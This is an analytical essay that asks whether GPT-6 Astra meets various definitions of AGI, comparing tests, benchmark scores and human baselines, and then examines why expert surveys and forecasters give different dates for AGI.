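The consultancy Forrester sided with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which judges Astra on learning, collaboration and building tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts concede that the learning they observed lasted only for one session, and that Astra is still an unreliable collaborator and needs close supervision. A system with these limits could hardly meet the "highly autonomous" requirement in OpenAI's charter.

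### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of researchers, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence proposed over more than seventy years. It kept Astra's own results separate from earlier models' results, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. This avoids treating a missing test as a failed one. According to Diario TI, the society cautiously concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI.

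For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had only results from earlier GPT models. Astra could probably do at least as well, but GPT-4.5 passed with one prompt and failed with another, so we can't assume Astra would pass without running the games. The Society also cites earlier models for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't explain from its design. That was demanding when programmers wrote every rule, but it may be far too easy for a language model, since its designers can rarely trace how it produced a given sentence.

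OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, within days of the AGI claims. The problem is whether the equations always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then turned it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. When the AGI Society wrote, mathematicians had not yet checked the result independently. Even if the proof is right, the other model discovered it, so only the formalisation is evidence about Astra.

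Sceptics also need to be careful about which model their evidence comes from. The economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", described asking an AI to move his old playlists to another music service. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The model was GPT-5.6, so his experience isn't direct evidence about Astra.

### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

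Marcus based his own verdict on a list that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up for a bet on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Taking the tasks in their listed order gives the following groups.

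| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text |
| | Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
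| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus estimated that Astra meets one or two of the ten tasks. He may be right, but no panel of judges has tested it. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for the video game task, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than small games on a coloured grid. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, which requires a system to convert the proofs in 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, but one proof from its own company is far less than that.

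Few people could pass, because even someone who managed all six tasks in the first two groups would still need two from the last group, such as a prize-worthy novel and a scientific revolution. By Chen and colleagues' principle, a standard that nearly everyone fails can't define general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage called eight successes strong evidence for generality, not a definition of it, which leaves open what fewer successes would mean. Similarly, running a marathon shows that someone is fit, but many fit people have never run one. Marcus used the list to refute a claim of AGI, but it can support such a claim much better than it can refute one.

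Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, because he also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. He didn't invent his list to keep Astra out, since it is ten months older than that definition and almost two years older than Astra. But he did choose the harder of his two standards when he replied to Huang. Even under the easier one, he could have objected that nobody had shown that Astra has lasting memory.

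### The verdicts side by side

| Definition or test | What it requires | What Astra has shown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Generality through language, even with many errors | Work in mathematics, coding, science and office tasks | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Near-full marks in very hard mathematics, mixed results elsewhere | Met, if the models of early 2026 met it |
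| Turing's game | Interrogators mistake it for the human about half the time | Nothing, though earlier OpenAI models passed | Never tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities, including memory storage | No published profile (GPT-5 scored 57 per cent) | Never tested |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | At least the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | No comparison with such adults across most tasks | Never tested |
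| Chollet's criterion | Nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Near-full marks on one set of games, in one harness | Tested only in part |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Between 41 and 73 per cent on three tests of computer and office work | Never tested |
| Huang in March 2026 | An agent creates an app worth a billion dollars | No known case | Not met |
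| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Not met, on that estimate |
| Nilsson's employment test | Most paid jobs, including physical ones | Nothing comparable | Never tested |

Proponents of the two definitions that Astra meets think earlier models already met them, so for these proponents Astra's release was not a turning point. The two definitions that it fails require feats that almost no person could achieve. Most of the untested definitions fall between these extremes and compare the machine with an ordinary adult or worker. Testers could test several of them now by giving Astra and a good sample of people the same tasks.

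The charter's row needs explaining because OpenAI did publish scores for practical work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports them alongside the charter's definition. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 65.7 per cent there, at roughly 75 minutes a task, while Astra reached 72.6 per cent and needed only about 40 minutes. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, Astra's score was 59.3 per cent. Its lowest score of the three was 41.4 per cent, on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a process with several steps. These scores are good evidence of progress, but they don't show how well a human worker would have done or how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

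Halperin looks for economic evidence in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They hardly moved when Astra appeared, which suggests that investors didn't expect a sudden boom, but not that they thought Astra lacked general intelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, AGI could exist for years before a boom.

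### Four choices that change the verdict

People who agree on the general idea of AGI still have to choose which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with, whether to judge the model alone or with its harness, and what score is enough. Three of these choices can change the verdict in a simple invented test that averages some of Astra's published scores. The shorter version uses four work scores, from OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 57.9 per cent. The longer version adds FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3.

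| Scores included | ARC-AGI-3 harness | Average (%) | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four work scores | – | 58 | Fail | Fail |
| All six scores | Standard | 65 | Pass | Fail |
| All six scores | Provider Adapter | 71 | Pass | Pass |

This average is not a valid measure of AGI, because the percentages have no common scale. But all three rows describe the same model, and an enthusiast and a sceptic could each quote the scores accurately and still support their own view by choosing a different row and pass mark.

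The choice of harness matters beyond ARC-AGI-3. Brockman's view of memory makes sense only if the notes count as part of the system, which Burnell and colleagues would accept and Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't. Marcus and Brundage set a budget instead of an all-or-nothing rule. Their judges may allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task, but not a system built for that task alone. They also let more than one system contribute, so another model's discovery could count towards their bet but not towards a claim about Astra.

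Users may also not get the system that OpenAI tested. Diario TI reports that OpenAI ran its evaluations in a research setting or through its API, and warned that ChatGPT may behave differently because it has other instructions and tools. People who judge Astra by its published scores may therefore be judging a different system from people who judge it after a week of using ChatGPT.

### Which people stand for humanity

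The invented test leaves out the fourth choice, the human baseline, because there is no common group of people to compare its scores with. The multiple-choice test MMLU shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its makers reported that untrained online workers answered 34.5 per cent of the questions correctly. No group of experts had sat the whole test, so they estimated, partly from the results of high-scoring exam candidates, that experts would answer 89.8 per cent. A model that scored 60 per cent would be far above human level by the first figure and far below it by the second.

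Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks have no human baseline, and many of the baselines that exist are weak. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. The studies already described suggest some common faults. The sample may be small or unrepresentative, and the people in it may have less time or fewer tools than the machine, or little reason to try hard.

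ARC Prize took more care than most over its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, but the baseline still has limits. It is roughly the median result of the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up and can depend on very few people. Suppose only two people complete a level, and they are a random sample of everyone who could. There is a 50 per cent chance that the true median lies between their results, because both may be faster than the median or both slower. With five people, the chance that it lies between the fastest and slowest results rises to about 94 per cent (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). Sampling error is unlikely to explain why Astra beat the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but it could explain Astra's lead on a single level.

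### Judging the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a procedure for disputes like this one without proposing another definition of AGI. It sorts existing definitions by what they count as an achievement, scores each kind on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute, and then examines who controls each kind. The procedure is meant for those who have to live with definitions that others wrote, such as a government deciding whether to adopt a company's definition in a law.

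Aguilera Briones demonstrated the procedure on the typical claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of levels, as in Morris and colleagues | Not certified |
| A profile of mental abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Not certified |
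| Efficiency in learning new skills, as in Chollet | Not certified |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Nothing, because the term is too confused | Refuses to answer yes or no |

The claim is persuasive partly because "a well-educated adult" suggests the full range of an adult's abilities, while "many cognitive tasks" lets the speaker leave out whatever the machine can't do.

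Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone. Nobody has checked whether others would reach the same scores, and the paper says such tests are still needed. The demonstration used evidence from 2024 and 2025. Its verdict on learning efficiency relied on ARC-AGI-2 results that later models have far surpassed, so repeating the demonstration with Astra might well change that verdict. The verdict on mental abilities would be harder to change because it depended on a lack of long-term memory, and nobody has published a long-term memory score for Astra.

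Even a reader who ignores the scores can use the questions about control: who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the standard.

Nvidia gains a lot if customers believe that its chips produced AGI. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, and the 400,000 chips that Huang mentioned are future sales. Crusoe, whose chief executive started the exchange, was raising about $3 billion. The immediate gain is easy to exaggerate, since Nvidia's shares fell by 2 per cent on the next trading day, although those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15 per cent. Nvidia's and Crusoe's interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on Huang's word, and he gave none.

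OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and sells the product, and no outside body has to certify the result now that its agreement with Microsoft no longer requires it. Its leaders use the term in different ways. Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before Information Age's article, while Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which Jakub Pachocki called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company later cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Neither the essay nor the cancellation shows whether Astra is AGI, since a system can be dangerous without being general.

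Critics have interests too. Marcus has publicly doubted language models for years, and a verdict of AGI would damage his record. The money in his bet with Brundage matters less, because both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity. They also agreed to let a panel acceptable to both decide. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of converting proofs, they softened it and published the change with the bet. Huang, by contrast, dropped his billion-dollar benchmark without comment, so readers of his September post can't tell which failures by Astra would have made him withhold the claim.

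## Why expert forecasts of AGI differ

Marcus and Brundage's bet can be settled because they specified the tasks and a deadline. Most people who forecast AGI give a date without specifying the tasks. If two of them give different dates, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, what it has to achieve, or both.

Suppose Anna expects AGI in 2028 and Ben expects it in 2060. Anna means a system that can do most office work, while Ben means one that can do every job, including plumbing. Ben would say 2035 for office work, so by Anna's definition they are seven years apart, and the other 25 years of the gap come from the difference in definitions. But Anna would say 2040 for every job, so by Ben's definition they are 20 years apart, and definitions account for only 12 years. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of their disagreement is about definitions.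 Making these calculations also requires knowing when each person expects the other's version of AGI. Forecasters rarely provide that, but some surveys come close.

### One group of researchers, two questions

AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour, which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts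 told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The 1,714 answers to the first question gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, while the 774 answers to the second gave the same chance by 2116.

Neither year is a median answer, although people often describe them that way. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves:

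F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the machines will exist by year t, and the headline date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50 per cent. Someone who answers "never" adds almost nothing to the average. If a tenth of respondents answered that way, the others would have to average about 56 per cent for the overall average to reach 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

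The 69-year gap matters because the date for automating every occupation shouldn't be later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants got one question and others got the other, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted himself. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views about AI. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expect machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, for two human generations before every job becomes automatable.

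The gap has appeared in every survey. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have considered adoption despite being told not to.

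| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2138 in the first row comes from the 122-year wait given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The answers also predate every model that people called AGI in 2026.

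Even when the definition of AGI is fixed, asking for years rather than probabilities can shift experts' forecasts by more than a decade. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which they would give machine intelligence a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. It asked the other half for the chances of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached 50 per cent after 17 years and the second group's after 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

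Changing the definition can also make surprisingly little difference to forecasts. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked AI experts and others when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert answer was 2061, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. AI Impacts' 2016 survey produced the same year, even though its definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The samples differed, but experts should have expected machines to reach the much easier target sooner. Many respondents may react more to the general idea of human-level AI, and to examples the survey has just brought to mind, than to the exact definition.

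### One definition, different people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares different groups' answers to one question. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI for them as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

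- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding because a system that excelled at every office job except auditing would not meet it. It avoids one problem with economic definitions by specifying which year's workers the system is compared with. But a footnote to the same announcement instead describes the target as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

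The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. This three-year difference is much smaller than the 17-year difference that came from changing the form of the answer in AI Impacts' survey.

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century. They put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' conditional estimates of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts the date around 2057. This is approximate, because the institute took each median separately.

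Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of them will vote that AGI exists, so they have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will take five more years to agree should answer 2040. Although the definition sets exact percentages, panellists don't have to test a system in every occupation before they vote.

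Forecasts of how a panel will vote are easy to misread. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, which its first report, in 2025, described as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress. But the same average could come from very different beliefs. Every expert might be certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose the scenario, in which case nobody would expect it to win, or every expert might see a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel would choose it. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* records, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gives the figure as a chance.

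Other groups differ by more than experts and superforecasters do. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Laypeople used to expect it sooner than experts. Walsh's non-experts said 2039, and Americans surveyed by GovAI in 2018 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2026. But in 2026, laypeople gave a later date than experts on one precise question from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked when AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

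People inside AI companies tend to expect faster change than people outside them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff may know more because they use unreleased systems. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and many gain financially if others expect it too. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

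Experts who are given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about what it means if it is loose. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. Those who thought AGI already existed and those who thought it impossible can hardly have had the same thing in mind. "A wide range" can mean most of what Astra does well or everything that an adult can learn.

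### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Among all respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a respondent could think that AGI needs a new idea and also expect that idea next year. Critics of the AI companies often cite the figure as a forecast that AGI is far off.

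In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent thought it existed already or would within five years. These shares add up to 118.4 per cent, so at least 18.4 per cent of respondents, about 19 people, held both views. Both surveys also leave open what counts as a current approach. A reasoning model that writes notes to itself and checks its own programs could be described as a language model with additions or as something new, and respondents' answers may depend on which description they prefer.

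### Metaculus's bundles of tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. To avoid a vague definition, each question lists tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
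| Score 90 per cent on sentences whose pronouns need common sense to interpret | Average 90 per cent on MMLU, with at least 75 per cent in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

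Much the same community of Metaculus forecasters puts two targets, both called general AI, about four years apart. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker target, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. In 2020, forecasters thought the harder target was several decades away.

A forecast that requires all four tests to be passed depends on when the last one is passed, so a single hard test can determine the date. If the tests were independent and each had an 84 per cent chance of being within reach by some year, the chance that all four would be within reach by then would be only about 50 per cent (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). The leading models already scored above 90 per cent on MMLU in early 2025, so the 2032 date probably depends largely on when robots will be able to build model cars. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition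 leaves out such work.

The weaker bundle has a different problem because it refers to the Loebner Prize contest, which was last held in 2019. The words "of the type" allow Metaculus to accept a similar test, but somebody has to decide which tests are similar. Judges might disagree about GPT-4.5's result in San Diego, for example, because it depended on the prompt. The SAT condition is also a problem because a model that has read much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten of the exams. On a strict reading, no such model could qualify, no matter how good it is at mathematics.

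If no one runs a required test any more, the question can stay open after machines are able to pass it. Forecasters then have to guess what the question's administrators will accept, and their median date may move later even if their view of AI hasn't changed. This may partly explain why the median for the weaker target was still two years away in July 2026. Marcus and Brundage avoided some of this trouble by agreeing in advance on a panel of judges.

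### Narrower events and individual forecasts

Some forecasters now predict a narrower event instead of AGI. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. In 2026, its forecasters expected one around the end of the decade. An automated coder might still need people to choose the experiments, and might not be able to audit a company or comfort a patient, so by most definitions predicting its arrival isn't the same as predicting AGI.

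METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI research would speed up if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. Questions like these can reveal when people agree about which results are coming but disagree about what would follow. However, eighteen people are too few for reliable medians.

One person can also give different dates for AGI, depending on the definition, without changing his mind about the pace of progress. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. Someone who shared his views but defined AGI by its use in the economy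 could give a date in the 2040s.

Other well-known forecasts come with equally different criteria.

| Person | Criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | Possibly as early as 2026 (said in 2024) |
| Demis Hassabis | All the mental abilities that people have | About an even chance by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | Any economically valuable task at human level or better | About a decade away (said in October 2025) |
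| Gary Marcus | Eight of the ten tasks in his bet | Not by the end of 2027 |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level intelligence, including an understanding of the physical world | No fixed date, and not through language models alone |

Amodei gives a much earlier date than Karpathy, even though his criterion is at least as demanding for mental work. If definitions explained most of the differences between forecasts, people with easier criteria would give earlier dates. Using Karpathy's standard for office jobs, Amodei would presumably give an even earlier year, so their definitions hide some of their disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

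The bet between Marcus and Brundage is better evidence of what Brundage believed in December 2024 than of what Marcus did. Brundage staked ten times as much as Marcus, so he breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least about 91 per cent (10/11). Marcus would expect to come out ahead even if he thought the chance of success was 80 per cent, so his accepting the bet doesn't show that he thought success was unlikely.

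### How much definitions explain

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divide the variation in the institute's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts

The total uncertainty in the panel's forecasts combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. Across all the panel's questions, each contributed roughly half. Suppose that experts' central dates for some event have a standard deviation of ten years, and that each expert's own forecast does too. The total standard deviation is then about 14 years (√200), and it would still be ten years if all the experts agreed on one central date.

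All the panellists answer the same wording, so differences between published definitions don't explain their disagreement. Some of the questions are quite precise. Wladawsky-Berger reports that experts were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter 30 per cent. They could all recognise such a proof, and they disagreed mainly about how soon AI would help produce one.

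Wording can easily account for the differences between surveys' headline dates, such as 2042 from AI Impacts and 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute, since it produced a much larger gap within a single survey. It accounts for much less of the disagreement between individuals who answer the same precise question. Nobody can calculate its share of the disagreement about AGI as a whole, because no survey described here asked the same people for dates under several definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities. If so, an average of dates from different surveys has no clear meaning, and a reader learns more from how each survey's date changes over time.

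Those changes are mostly towards earlier dates. AI Impacts' date for machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years, although each survey asked different researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the question and the respondents were the same, these increases must reflect changes of opinion.

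### How past forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checks some forecasts from its 2022 tournament, which had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should still happen about once in 43 cases.

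A more recent forecast may also prove too low. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast the longest software tasks that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. That was below the experts' median but already above the public's median of 3 hours.

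The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in November 2026 would settle the question about Millennium Prize Problems if mathematicians confirm it. The median expert had put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 60 per cent. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 had expected AI to need 27 years to solve such a problem. The reported proof doesn't clearly meet their target, because people set its direction.

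Others were at best early, including Minsky in 1970 and the Americans who gave human-level AI an even chance by 2026. Amodei gave 2026 only as the earliest year he thought possible, so he won't be wrong if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, but a forecast in that form is also hard to get wrong.

Researchers have been wrong about the order of events as well as their dates. In 2023 they expected that it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 22 before it could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. When AI Impacts asked which occupations would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. AI has since advanced much faster in those fields than in house wiring. Because the early successes came in the fields where AI improves fastest, while a definition of AGI that requires every occupation depends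 on the slowest, past errors don't justify moving every AGI forecast earlier by the same number of years.
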